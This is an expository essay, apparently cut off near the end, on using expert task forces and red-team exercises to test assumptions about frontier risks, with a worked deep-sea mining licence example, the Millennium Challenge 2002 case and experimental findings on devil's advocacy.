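# Expert task forces and red-teaming of decisions as tests of assumptions about frontier risks

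## What frontier risks are and why assumptions about them go untested

Expert task forces and red-team exercises are two ways to test what decision-makers assume about dangers they have little or no experience with. A task force is a temporary group of experts from several fields and sectors who are assigned to examine one question. A red team is a group of people outside a decision who challenge its evidence, assumptions and logic. In a red-team exercise, they test a plan or a management decision against a scenario. In June 2021 a council of experts recommended both as a response to frontier risks, which arise at a new technological, ecological or social frontier and whose likelihood, impact or both are unknown.

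The recommendation appears in the World Economic Forum's *Preparing for frontier risks in the new economy*, a chapter of *Building Back Broader* (2021), a white paper on recovery from Covid-19. The Forum, based in Geneva, hosts the annual meeting at Davos. Its Global Future Council on Frontier Risks had 30 members, including academics, insurers, United Nations officials and an adviser to Greenpeace.

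### What counts as a frontier risk

The council names four frontiers: new territory such as outer space, ecological limits, human communication, and the joining of people with technology, for instance through genetic enhancement. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might breach ecological limits. Some risks, such as those from brain-computer interfaces, involve two frontiers. "Frontier" has a broader meaning here than in AI policy, where it usually refers to the most capable models.

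A frontier risk is a new danger whose probability or size nobody can state with confidence. The economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for situations where one can put numbers on the outcomes, and called the rest "uncertainty". In his terms, most frontier risks are uncertainties, so there are no reliable figures for the standard calculation, which multiplies the probability of a loss by its size.

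A table in the chapter sets three levels of likelihood (low, high, unknown) against the same three levels of impact. The five cells where likelihood, impact or both are unknown count as frontier risks. The attacks of 11 September 2001 fall under low likelihood and high impact, and the financial crisis of 2008 under high likelihood and high impact, so neither is a frontier risk. A sudden release of methane from melting permafrost is one, since both its likelihood and its impact are unknown. By the same logic, an isolated data theft is also a frontier risk, though it is hard to see why it should be. The table lists AI weaponry under high likelihood, but the council writes that the likelihood of unforeseen damage from it is unknown. These statements are consistent only if the table refers to the arrival of the weapons and the text to the harm they do.

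The examples from 2001 and 2008 illustrate two kinds of danger that the council wants to distinguish from frontier risks. "Grey rhinos", a phrase from a 2016 book by Michele Wucker, who sat on the council, are large, likely threats that arrive after a series of warnings. "Black swans", a term Nassim Nicholas Taleb made famous, are severe, extremely rare and almost impossible to predict. People who ignore a grey rhino neglect evidence they already have, but there is almost no evidence of a black swan beforehand. With a frontier risk, people know enough to name the danger but too little to judge its size. The categories are close to each other. Parrado and Woods, the council's co-chairs, count pandemics among the grey rhinos in *What are frontier risks and how can we prepare for them?* (2021), but the council's table lists a human-engineered pandemic among the risks of unknown likelihood.

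Five months earlier the council had used the term more narrowly. Its list of nine frontier risks in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) ranged from accidental war to a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles, and the accompanying press release, *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021), called them "high-impact, low-probability events". The June definition drops the claim that their probability is low, which is an improvement because calling an event improbable is an assumption, possibly the one that most needs testing.

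### Why the assumptions survive

The council gives three reasons for exploring these risks separately. Their early signs are often hard to detect, few people outside a small group of specialists understand them, and they are so uncertain that they could appear at any time and with any magnitude.

For these reasons, ordinary experience does not correct mistakes about frontier risks. Events test assumptions about familiar dangers even if nobody plans a test. An insurer who underestimates house fires, for example, loses money within a few years and raises the premium. Nobody has a run of past methane releases or engineered pandemics to learn from, so a wrong belief about them can last until the event itself. Past success can even strengthen a wrong belief. In *Making sense of frontier risks and identifying early warning signs*, Whiteman (2021), a professor of sustainability on the council, gives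 the example of commercial space flight, where earlier achievements could blind decision-makers to a growing quantity of debris. Whiteman adds that people tend to attach meaning to what they have noticed only once they have a plausible story for it, so a faint signal that fits no story can go unremarked.

The chapter also lists eleven causes of failure, which the council calls "pathologies", and gives most of them a sentence or two. They include cognitive bias, short political cycles and public distrust. The three that bear directly on assumptions are diffuse accountability, vague warnings and the gap between experts and decision-makers. Groupthink matters at least as much, but the council mentions it only when discussing remedies.

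Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to agree instead of examining alternatives. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a manual for civilian as well as military staff, describes two social pressures that help to explain it. People give more weight to those who hold power, and people who are uncertain look to others for guidance. The second pressure should be strongest for frontier risks, where everyone in the room is uncertain. The council pairs groupthink with siloed thinking, in which a department never sees the facts that would challenge its views. Either can produce a shared blind spot, an error that all members of a group are likely to miss for the same reason, so adding more members of the same kind does not fix it.

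Assumptions also go untested when accountability is diffuse, because nobody has the job of checking what the organisation believes about a risk that nobody owns. The council expects few frontier risks to fall neatly to one government agency, and suggests naming an owner where possible. It lists as a separate cause the financial or legal obligations that may follow once someone acknowledges a risk, which can deter people from taking ownership. Peter Gluckman, formerly chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, met this reluctance among people who manage public risks. In Koi Tū's *Investment in mitigating risk is always a difficult Government decision*, he describes some who feared that openness would create alarm and others who denied the analyses or found reasons to avoid accountability. Officials who leave an assumption untested avoid finding a problem they would have to pay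 to fix, and can later claim that nobody knew about it.

Warnings from outside might break this silence if they were specific enough. Florence Gaub, a security analyst on the council, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) that most warnings of a pandemic before 2020 were too vague. They did not specify how lethal or transmissible the disease would be, or roughly when it would come, and they offered few recommendations. Gaub compares them to a warning of war that leaves out the place, the date and the weapons. A reader can agree with such a warning without doing anything differently, because it doesn't contradict any particular belief.

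Gaub recommends describing risks in detail, with local consequences and stated probabilities, and without "could" or "might". This advice suits frontier risks poorly. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable but more believable (Gaub cites this fallacy to explain why detail persuades), and a forecaster who removes "might" when the likelihood is unknown claims more than anyone knows. It is better to be precise about the plan. An expert who cannot say when a pandemic will start may still be able to say that a hospital's stock of masks would last nine days.

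That requires experts to have seen the plan, and often they have not. The council warns that fragmentation between risk experts, scientists and decision-makers can lead to "isolated policy choices". Whiteman observes that climate scientists, senior executives, officials and local citizens may not regularly interact, and that few people can master virology or ocean physics at short notice. Gluckman and Bardsley, in *Uncertain but inevitable*, study the same divide between experts, officials and politicians in New Zealand, and argue that countries need to rethink how they prepare for high-impact risks. Scientists seldom know which beliefs about a hazard a budget relies on, and officials cannot tell which of those beliefs a specialist would dispute. A load-bearing assumption, one whose failure would force the plan to change, can therefore go untested for years.

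### The two proposals

Under the heading "Call out and test assumptions", the World Economic Forum chapter recommends bringing in people with different perspectives. It proposes that governments and civil society set up task forces of "diverse, cross-sectoral experts" to investigate a specific frontier, such as deep-sea exploration. It also proposes that governments, civil society and businesses invite senior experts to "peer review crisis or management decisions in a scenario-based exercise", which the council calls "red-teaming", to test decision-making and foresight about frontier risks.

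A task force starts with a frontier and may report before anyone has a decision to make about it, whereas a red-team exercise starts with a decision and covers whatever that decision depends on. The council offers no guidance on how to choose the members, the mandate or the scenario.

The white paper's passage on expert task forces and red-teaming cites no trial, past case or other reference to show that either method works. Its one worked example, Swissgrid, illustrates a third suggestion, a direct line between risk managers and front-line staff. Swissgrid, which operates Switzerland's electricity network, gives employees an app for reporting risks, anonymously if they wish, and holds regular risk workshops. The white paper is meant to invite comment and further debate, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a clinical trial, but its proposals for task forces and red-teaming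 are still hypotheses, though plausible ones.

Practitioners have also been confident on weak evidence. In its red teaming handbook, the UK Ministry of Defence cites the official inquiry into the Iraq War, which found that ministers had presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. The ministry sees "a strong argument" that red teaming could have produced a more robust analysis. That may be true, but nobody can rerun the decision to check. The same edition of the handbook, dated the same month as the council's chapter, puts less emphasis on formal red teams because they take time to form and organisations often lack the resources. Instead, it teaches staff to apply the techniques to their everyday work. This is faster and takes fewer resources, but it gives up much of what the council was asking for, since an insider with good habits of thought may still share other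 insiders' blind spots.

### Red-teaming of decisions, networks and AI models

The term "red team" has spread from military planning to computer security and then to AI, and its meaning has changed along the way. Under the Ministry of Defence's definition, which concerns decisions, a red team subjects an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions" to rigorous analysis and challenge. The UK Resilience Academy uses the same definition in its guidance. A standing example is the Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which gives the British defence secretary independent advice, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a post on a government blog. In the United States, the army's red-team school defines the practice as a way to avoid groupthink, tunnel vision and "mirror imaging", which means assuming that an adversary thinks as you do, according to a handbook excerpt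 on the website OODA Loop. Within defence, a red team also differs from a red cell, which plays the adversary, because a red team questions its own side's reasoning and need not play anyone.

The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Manager* (2026) describes red-teaming in computer security as an imitation of a real attacker, designed to evade detection, that tests whether an organisation's defences hold. AI red-teaming descends from this practice. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming* defines it as a structured process in which authorised experts imitate attacks or manipulation to find weaknesses in an AI system. In practice it has often meant typing hostile prompts into a chatbot, and CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* criticises this narrower use for abandoning part of the cybersecurity meaning. The usual aim, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), is coverage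 of all the harms a system might cause.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, see a significant gap between red teaming's original purpose as an exercise in critical thinking and its current use to find flaws in individual models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes a related criticism from a computer security perspective, that testers focus on the model and overlook easier ways to cause the same harm. A company could fix every flaw that hostile prompts expose in a model and still never ask whether its decision to release the model rests on a sound forecast of who will use it. Only a red team in the original sense, which is the sense relevant to frontier risks here, would ask that question.

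### Detection and uptake

Detection means finding a false assumption or a flaw in a plan before events expose it. Uptake means changing a plan, budget or rule because of what a task force or exercise found. Detection does not guarantee uptake. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* reports that, in conflict prevention, data may show that violence is close in places where nobody has the capacity to respond quickly. Early-warning systems may also pick up the violence without explaining its causes, which leaves officials unsure what to do. Researchers are still studying where exactly warnings get lost between the analyst and the minister. Leiden University's *Warnings* project, which runs from 2024 to 2028, follows signals through organisations in the Netherlands, NATO and the European Union.

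Given Gaub's criticism, Covid-19 is a weaker example than it seems of a risk that was detected but not acted on. The World Economic Forum said in January 2021 that its annual risk report had highlighted pandemics since 2006 and that the world had now seen the effects of ignoring preparation. But listing pandemics among global risks does not identify a false assumption in any particular plan. A health ministry could have read the list each year without learning what was wrong with its own preparations.

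Each case of a task force or a red-team exercise therefore raises three questions: what did the group test, what did it detect, and what changed as a result? What the group tests depends heavily on who writes the mandate, since a sponsor can assign excellent experts to examine premises that were never in doubt. Showing that the group detected a false assumption requires a record that the organisation held it and that the outsiders found it false before events exposed it. An exercise that finds nothing may mean that the plan was sound or that the test was weak. Change is the easiest of the three to observe but the hardest to attribute, because governments and companies also revise their plans after elections, budget cuts and disasters. Nor does prompt action on the challengers' advice prove that they were right, since organisations can also act promptly on bad advice.

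## How a task force and a red-team exercise are designed

Two manuals supply much of the practical guidance that the council left out. One is the Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook*, which covers how to set up a team and examine a plan. The other describes assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research institution, developed for the US Army around 1990. Both manuals are military, so an invented civilian example helps show how the parts fit together.

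Suppose a company asks a regulator for a licence to test a mining machine on the deep seabed. For 90 days the machine would collect metal-rich nodules from a plain 4,000 metres down, stirring up a cloud of sediment, or plume. A marine reserve begins 9 kilometres down-current. The regulator's staff have drafted a plan to grant the licence, assuming the plume will settle before it reaches the reserve. Nobody knows how likely that is, because nobody has run a machine of this size at this site.

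A task force could have started a year earlier, before any company applied, by examining what regulators believe about how the deep seabed recovers from disturbance. A red-team exercise would test the draft licence.

### Mandate and owner

The UK Ministry of Defence wants every red team to have a sponsor, who sets what its handbook calls the "exam question", defines the scope and gives the team authority to do the work. In the licence case, a good exam question is which beliefs behind the draft licence, if false, would lead the regulator to refuse it or change its terms, and how good the evidence is for each. "Is deep-sea mining safe?" is too broad for a small team, while "Has the company met the conditions?" is too narrow because it leaves out the regulator's own beliefs.

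The sponsor should be someone who can change the decision, in this case the head of licensing rather than the head of research. But that person may already have promised the minister a licence by the summer. The Ministry of Defence warns that an unscrupulous user can use a red team for "hatchet jobs", and a sponsor who wants approval can also misuse one by keeping the awkward premise out of scope. One safeguard is to have a second official approve the question and to bar the sponsor from narrowing it once work has begun.

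According to the handbook, the sponsor must also be prepared to accept the findings and act on them. Taken literally, this goes too far, and a promise to give a reasoned reply is enough. Red teams make mistakes, and a sponsor who promises in advance to agree with them hands the decision to people who will not be accountable for it.

A task force's mandate is harder to carry out because there may be no plan to examine. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report on the method for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) found that tentative plans reveal less about their writers' beliefs than mature ones, because the writers have not yet had to make the trade-offs that expose those beliefs. Where no plan exists, the mandate should name substitutes. For example, a task force on the deep seabed could read draft regulations, budgets, speeches and testimony, and interview the officials who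 wrote them.

The Ministry of Defence would ideally form a new team for each project, but the British defence secretary's challenge office, which Modern Civil Service describes, is a standing body. A standing team already has access and working methods, but its members may pick up the habits of the organisation they are supposed to challenge.

### Membership

Members are independent if they did not write the plan, have no stake in the decision, and report to the sponsor instead of the planners. The Ministry of Defence sees independence as the main advantage of an external team, but admits that planners may resent outsiders or dismiss them as too ignorant to comment. It recommends including both experienced experts on the topic and intelligent, analytical people who know nothing about it.

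For the licence, the experts might be an oceanographer, a deep-sea biologist and a marine engineer. The others might be an air-accident investigator, a contract lawyer and an insurance loss adjuster. The oceanographer would know whether anyone had checked the plume model against measurements at that depth, while the loss adjuster would be more likely to ask who pays for the monitoring ship if the company runs out of money.

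According to the handbook, a team can have two to 20 members but works best with four to eight, ideally six. With fewer than four, a team begins to lack diversity of thought, and with more than eight, members contribute less and the discussion becomes hard to manage.

An identity associated with the social scientist Scott Page shows what a group gains when its members differ. For any set of numerical forecasts:

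squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The proof splits each forecaster's error into two parts, the difference between the forecast and the group's average and the difference between that average and the truth. When the sum of these parts is squared and averaged across the group, the cross-term disappears because the forecasts' differences from their average add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance of the forecasts plus the squared error of their average, and rearranging the terms gives the identity.

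Suppose three experts forecast that the plume will travel 4, 8 and 12 kilometres, and it travels 10. Their squared errors are 36, 4 and 4, which average 14.67. The forecasts average 8, with a variance of 10.67. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 14.67 − 10.67 = 4. Two of the experts did as well as the average forecast, but nobody could have known beforehand which two.

If all three had learned from the same faulty plume model, they might have said 3, 4 and 5. The average squared error would then be 36.67 and the variance 0.67, so combining their forecasts would have reduced the squared error only slightly, to 36.

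The identity holds for any set of numbers, including bad guesses, so it doesn't prove that more diversity is always better. If a fourth person who forecasts 0 kilometres joins the original three experts, the variance rises from 10.67 to 20, but the average squared error rises more, from 14.67 to 36, and the squared error of the average goes from 4 to 16. The differences between members need to come from differences in what they know.

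The average forecast could also mislead in the licence case. It puts the end of the plume at 8 kilometres, short of the reserve, which begins at 9, but the plume reaches 10. The licence depends on whether the plume reaches the reserve, and only the expert who forecast 12 kilometres got that right. A team that reported only the average would have left out the most useful forecast, so it should also report the range and each forecaster's reasons.

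When a team is looking for flaws, it may be enough for one member to spot each flaw. If each of six reviewers independently has a 0.3 probability of catching a false assumption, the probability that all six miss it is 0.7^6, or about 0.12. The group therefore catches it with probability of about 0.88. This argument for using a team depends heavily on the reviewers being independent.

Now suppose that all six reviewers share a blind spot that hides half of the false assumptions, and that each reviewer catches any given one of the rest with probability 0.6. A single reviewer still catches 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the total, the same as before. The group catches 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^6), or about 0.50, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot raise that share above half.

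Replacing one of the six reviewers with an outsider can help more than adding reviewers like the original six. Suppose the outsider catches any false assumption, inside the blind spot or not, with probability 0.3, and so is no better on average than the other reviewers. The group now catches 0.3 of the false assumptions in the blind spot and 0.99 of the rest, so its overall rate rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Adding a seventh reviewer of the original kind would leave it at 0.50.

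Nobody knows how large the blind spot is, and an outsider who spots something must still persuade five specialists to write it down. The Ministry of Defence addresses the second problem with a rule that everyone in a discussion speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and senior people speak last.

### The list of assumptions

Dewar, Builder and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. The definition deliberately does not depend on whether the assertion is true, since people disagree about which of their beliefs are facts. Their report calls load-bearing assumptions "important". Dewar switched to "load-bearing" in his 2002 book, which shares the report's title, *Assumption-Based Planning*.

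An assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The 1993 report discusses an army concept which assumed that American troops would fight alongside allies. The army had spent a great deal preparing for this, but its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the concept would be in serious trouble if they were not.

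The RAND team found 23 assumptions in that concept, 15 that planners had written down and eight that were implicit. In the sample of these that the team published, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

The team suggests finding unwritten assumptions by looking for sentences that express a choice and asking what would have to be true for that choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" reveals more than "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", because an army could sensibly choose defence but none would choose to produce worse soldiers. In the draft licence, the promise of "rigorous monitoring" reveals little for the same reason, but the decision to put every sensor within 5 kilometres of the machine makes sense only if the plume stays close.

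The Ministry of Defence adds a list of words to look out for, such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown". For each assumption, reviewers ask what evidence supports it, whether it was once true but no longer is, when it might fail, and what the plan would need if it failed. They then rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported.

It also helps to show the list to someone new. Dewar recommends labelling it as all the load-bearing assumptions "we could think of", which encourages them to add something obvious that the planners missed. In his experience, some of the most critical assumptions turn up this way.

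A load-bearing assumption needs attention if it is also vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break it within the planning horizon. The choice of horizon can therefore determine whether an assumption counts as vulnerable, regardless of the evidence. The assumption that seabed animals will return within ten years cannot fail during the 90 days of the mining trial, but it may well fail over 30 years. A red team should question the horizon as well as the list of assumptions.

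For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the method produces a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar gives the example of a man who plans a dinner date and owns an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. For the licence, the signposts and actions might be as follows.

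| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plume settles before it reaches the reserve | Sensors at 6 km record sediment above a set level | Run the machine more slowly when the current is strong | Write a power to halt the trial into the licence |
| Monitoring continues throughout the trial | The survey ship reports a fault or a crew shortage | Inspect the ship before departure | Reserve a second ship |
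| The company can pay for any damage | Its cash falls below an agreed level | Require quarterly accounts | Hold a bond before mining starts |

A list of assumptions can grow so long that it has to be shortened. Dewar, Builder and colleagues held that planners should not do this alone, because removing an assumption also removes options that the leadership should decide on. In a red-team exercise, the greater danger is that leaders will delete assumptions that embarrass them. Leaders may choose which assumptions to examine first, but the full list should stay in the record.

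### The scenario

Organisations often commission scenarios from consultants, but Dewar observes that even well-researched scenarios can be hard to relate to any decision the organisation faces. He proposes instead describing a world in which one of the plan's load-bearing assumptions has failed, so that each scenario is relevant to the plan from the start.

For the sake of the exercise, the planner treats a plausible failure as certain and asks what would follow. This suits frontier risks because it doesn't require an estimate of how probable the failure is. The organisers can make the details as vivid as they like, since nobody is claiming that the scenario is likely.

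The Ministry of Defence has a similar technique, the pre-mortem. Participants imagine that the plan has failed spectacularly, name the immediate causes, and trace each one back to a decision in the plan. For more uncertain situations, the handbook recommends combining two critical factors to get four scenarios. If the factors are whether the current is weak or strong and whether the company is solvent or insolvent, the worst scenario combines a strong current with an insolvent company, so sediment drifts towards the reserve while nobody is paying for the survey ship. Reviewers who broke one assumption at a time might never consider this case.

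A tabletop exercise could begin on day 12 of the trial. Sensors at 6 kilometres record twice the expected sediment. A storm is forcing the survey ship back to port, and the company warns that each idle day will cost it £400,000. The red team asks who can stop the machine, on what evidence and by what time. If the regulator's staff give three different answers, the exercise has revealed a flaw, regardless of how the real plume would have behaved.

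### The rules of play

Before an exercise starts, the organisers must decide which moves the red team may make, what each side knows, who judges the outcomes, and when anyone may change the rules or restart the exercise. The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002 is a well-known example of how such rules can defeat the purpose of a test.

U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002 on the orders of Congress and called it the largest joint experiment the country had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 participants. It was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with the help of superior information. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002), an official Pentagon story from the week before the exercise started, began by remarking that combat is the wrong place to discover that a theory of warfare does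 not work.

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) is the fullest account and draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The exercise cost $250 million. It was set in 2007 and matched a US force with a staff of 350 against 90 people playing an enemy that resembled Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy. Most writers call his group a red team, but in the Ministry of Defence's terms it was a red cell because it played an adversary. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had announced that the exercise would be "free play" and that the opposing force could win.

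Early in the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise, the US side issued an ultimatum that included surrender. Van Riper, who led the opposing force, concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, with missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. The US side had some warning. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) quotes an intelligence assessment from before the exercise that his aircraft seemed to be training for a near-simultaneous strike on a valuable American unit.

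Kernan then had the ships refloated because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a forced landing, which required a fleet, and they were available for only 36 hours. According to Van Riper's report, the controllers ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, although a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare had judged the damage to be much heavier. Van Riper writes that the ruling reflected the minimum number of ships the US side needed to carry on.

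The controllers also forbade Van Riper's side to fire on the transport aircraft bringing in American troops, and ordered it to leave air defences in the open where US forces could destroy them. They did not let him use chemical weapons, which were part of his strategy. The rules for night fighting changed repeatedly within a few days, and under one version the enemy "will not initiate combat but Blue may" (Blue was the US side). From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. On 5 August, when the US side could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, the controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender.

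The organisers had practical reasons for much of this, and Van Riper recorded many of them. They had too few staff to run the game around the clock. Real operations had left the computer that tracked US deployments short of memory, so the enemy could not shoot down an aircraft on its way to the region. Kernan said afterwards that the exercise had never been about winning or losing, and that he regretted the words "free play". His deputy denied that anyone had "cooked" the books. Senior officials claimed that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts.

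Joint Forces Command's final report undermines this defence. According to the passage Zenko quotes, the opposing force's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and the scripting ensured an American victory.

Restarting the game was reasonable, because thousands of troops were in place and ending it after the first battle would have wasted a costly training opportunity. But the command had promised to find out whether the concept worked against an enemy who chooses his own moves, and a scripted landing can show only that troops are able to carry out a landing. The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper also quotes, had defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, so almost any result would have counted as a success.

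Zenko complains that most accounts rely on Van Riper's version alone, though Van Riper distrusted the concept before the exercise began and set out to beat it. The simulation also had faults that helped him. US ships in the model could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, and after specialists found this, the naval expert took one cruiser off the list of losses. Other faults helped the US fleet, which by Van Riper's count fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had in 2007, even on an optimistic delivery schedule. These errors do not cancel out, so it is unwise to treat the 19 ships as a forecast. The surprise was still a real finding, because the American commander, B. B. Bell, and his staff had not prepared for an enemy who attacked first. Bell accepted this and later set up at least 20 red teams of his own.

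For the mining licence, the organisers should write down before the exercise which results would count against the plan. An umpire from outside both the regulator and the company should rule on what is physically possible and approve any change to the rules, with the reason in writing. If the red team shows on the first morning that nobody has the power to stop the machine, the organisers may give someone that power to rehearse the rest of the exercise, but the report should still include the original result as a finding about the licence as drafted.

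### The record and the duty to reply

Van Riper's report is a good model for a record, despite his anger. For each restriction, he notes what the controllers did, how much he thinks it affected the assessment, and often the reason they gave. He judged that the one-sided news broadcasts in the game had "only a minor impact", while the loss of an enemy commander free to think and adapt was "very significant".

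The record of the licence exercise should include the exact wording of each assumption, the document or person it came from, and the regulator's evidence for it. It should also include the team's finding, its confidence and any dissent, all dated, because the team has to detect a faulty assumption before events expose it. The Ministry of Defence asks that findings be fair, constructive and impersonal, but it also tells the team to state hard truths.

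Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders of Joint Forces Command and, according to Zenko, never received any feedback. A researcher requested the report in 2013, and the National Security Archive (2024) reports that the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agency reviews.

A duty to reply is meant to prevent this silence. The head of licensing would answer each finding in writing within, say, 30 days, by changing the licence, rejecting the finding with reasons, or ordering a study with an end date. A board that does not report to the head of licensing would see both the findings and the answers. The sponsor could still disagree, and later readers could compare the licence before and after for evidence that the findings were used.

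### What an exercise is worth

The parts of the design come together in an estimate of the expected benefit:

expected benefit = P(flaw) × P(detected) × P(acted on) × loss avoided − cost of the exercise − cost of false alarms

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the licence rests on a false load-bearing assumption. If it does, the team has a 0.5 chance of detecting the flaw, the figure for six reviewers with a shared blind spot. If the team detects it, there is a 0.4 chance that the regulator acts on the finding. Acting in time avoids £50 million in damage. The expected benefit before costs is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × £50 million, or £2 million.

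Doubling either detection from 0.5 to 1 or uptake from 0.4 to 0.8 raises this to £4 million. Doubling uptake is probably more feasible, because it may require only a better sponsor and a duty to reply, whereas no team detects everything. Replacing one member with the outsider who raised detection from 0.50 to 0.65 would add nearly £600,000.

False alarms complicate the comparison between detection and uptake. Suppose the exercise costs £300,000 and, when the licence is sound, the team raises a false alarm with probability 0.25. Suppose also that the regulator acts on a false alarm with probability 0.4, and that the delay costs £5 million. The expected cost of false alarms is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 × £5 million, or £400,000, which leaves a net benefit of £1.3 million. If the regulator were twice as likely to act on any finding, it would also act on twice as many false alarms, and the net benefit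 would be £2.9 million. Perfect detection with no extra false alarms would give £3.3 million. Uptake is worth as much as detection only if officials can tell good findings from bad ones, which is another reason to require them to explain their decisions.

For a frontier risk, nobody knows the first number in the formula, the chance of a serious flaw. But the organisers can calculate how high that chance must be for the exercise to pay for itself. With these costs, it must be above about 8 per cent. Judging whether a new kind of licence is more than 8 per cent likely to contain such a flaw is easier than defending 0.2 as an estimate. The loss may be just as uncertain, so the organisers should repeat the calculation with a low and a high figure for it.

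### Measuring detection

Dewar, Builder and colleagues, who developed assumption-based planning, acknowledged that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works. They proposed asking instead whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because planners may find a method useful even if it does not work.

Dewar's later evidence comes from his own practice. In 1987 his team found that a proposed army doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that America would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the army changed the text. In late 2000 the team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans depended on continued economic growth, and the market fell before the company had fully considered the alternative. Both are plausible examples of the team detecting a false assumption, and in the first the army also acted on the finding. Neither case shows how many false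 assumptions the team missed.

Planted errors can help measure how well a red team detects false assumptions. Before the exercise, someone outside the team inserts a known number of false assumptions into the team's copy of the plan and seals the list. If the team finds six out of ten, its measured detection rate is 0.6. With only ten errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.31 to 0.83. Results from several exercises would narrow it. The team should know that the plan contains planted errors, and the organisers must remove them before anyone makes a decision from that copy.

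The same count gives a rough estimate of how many genuine flaws the team missed. If the team also finds nine genuine flaws, and these are as easy to find as planted ones, the plan had about 15 genuine flaws, and about six remain undiscovered.

That condition often fails, and the test then overstates how many real errors the reviewers find. People can plant only errors they can imagine. If an oceanographer plants errors for a team of oceanographers, all of the errors may fall outside the blind spot they share. The six reviewers in the earlier calculation would then find more than 99 per cent of the planted errors but only half of the real ones. The planter should therefore come from another field, or take the errors from old plans whose assumptions later proved false, with the names and dates changed. True statements that look doubtful are also worth adding, to measure false alarms.

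Comparing a red team with ordinary review shows what it adds to the checks an organisation already makes. The regulator would give the same draft licence to its usual reviewers and to the red team, with equal time and no contact between them. A panel that did not know who had written each comment would then judge which findings were correct and important. If the usual reviewers found 12 valid flaws and the red team found 10, eight of them the same, the red team would have added two. Those two could still justify the cost if one was the missing power to stop the machine.

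A single licence would reveal little about the effect of a red-team exercise. A regulator with 40 applications could randomly assign 20 to receive an exercise in addition to ordinary review, then compare how much the two sets of licences changed and what went wrong later. However, few organisations make 40 comparable decisions about a frontier risk, and serious accidents may be too rare to compare. Signposts allow predictions to be checked earlier. If sensors 6 kilometres from the machine record heavy sediment in the second week, the regulator can look up who predicted it before the plume reaches the reserve.

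## What experiments show about organised dissent, role-play and mixed groups

Researchers can give the same problem to dozens of groups in a week, and they have tested most parts of a red-team exercise this way. The participants were usually students, and the researchers often already knew the answer to the problem. The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. A method that makes people list more reasons a plan could fail, or feel less sure of the plan, does not necessarily help them find the flaw in it.

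### Devil's advocates and rival plans

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a plan without having to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate before the group decides.

In a 1986 article in the *Academy of Management Journal*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with consensus, in which members talk until they agree. Groups of business students analysed a case, and judges rated the assumptions they brought out and their recommendations. Groups that used either form of organised conflict scored higher on both than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again and to accept the decision, which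 matters to a sponsor who needs the planners to carry it out.

Students have no plans of their own to defend, so Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner ran the same comparison with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning (*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, 1989). Organised conflict again did better than consensus.

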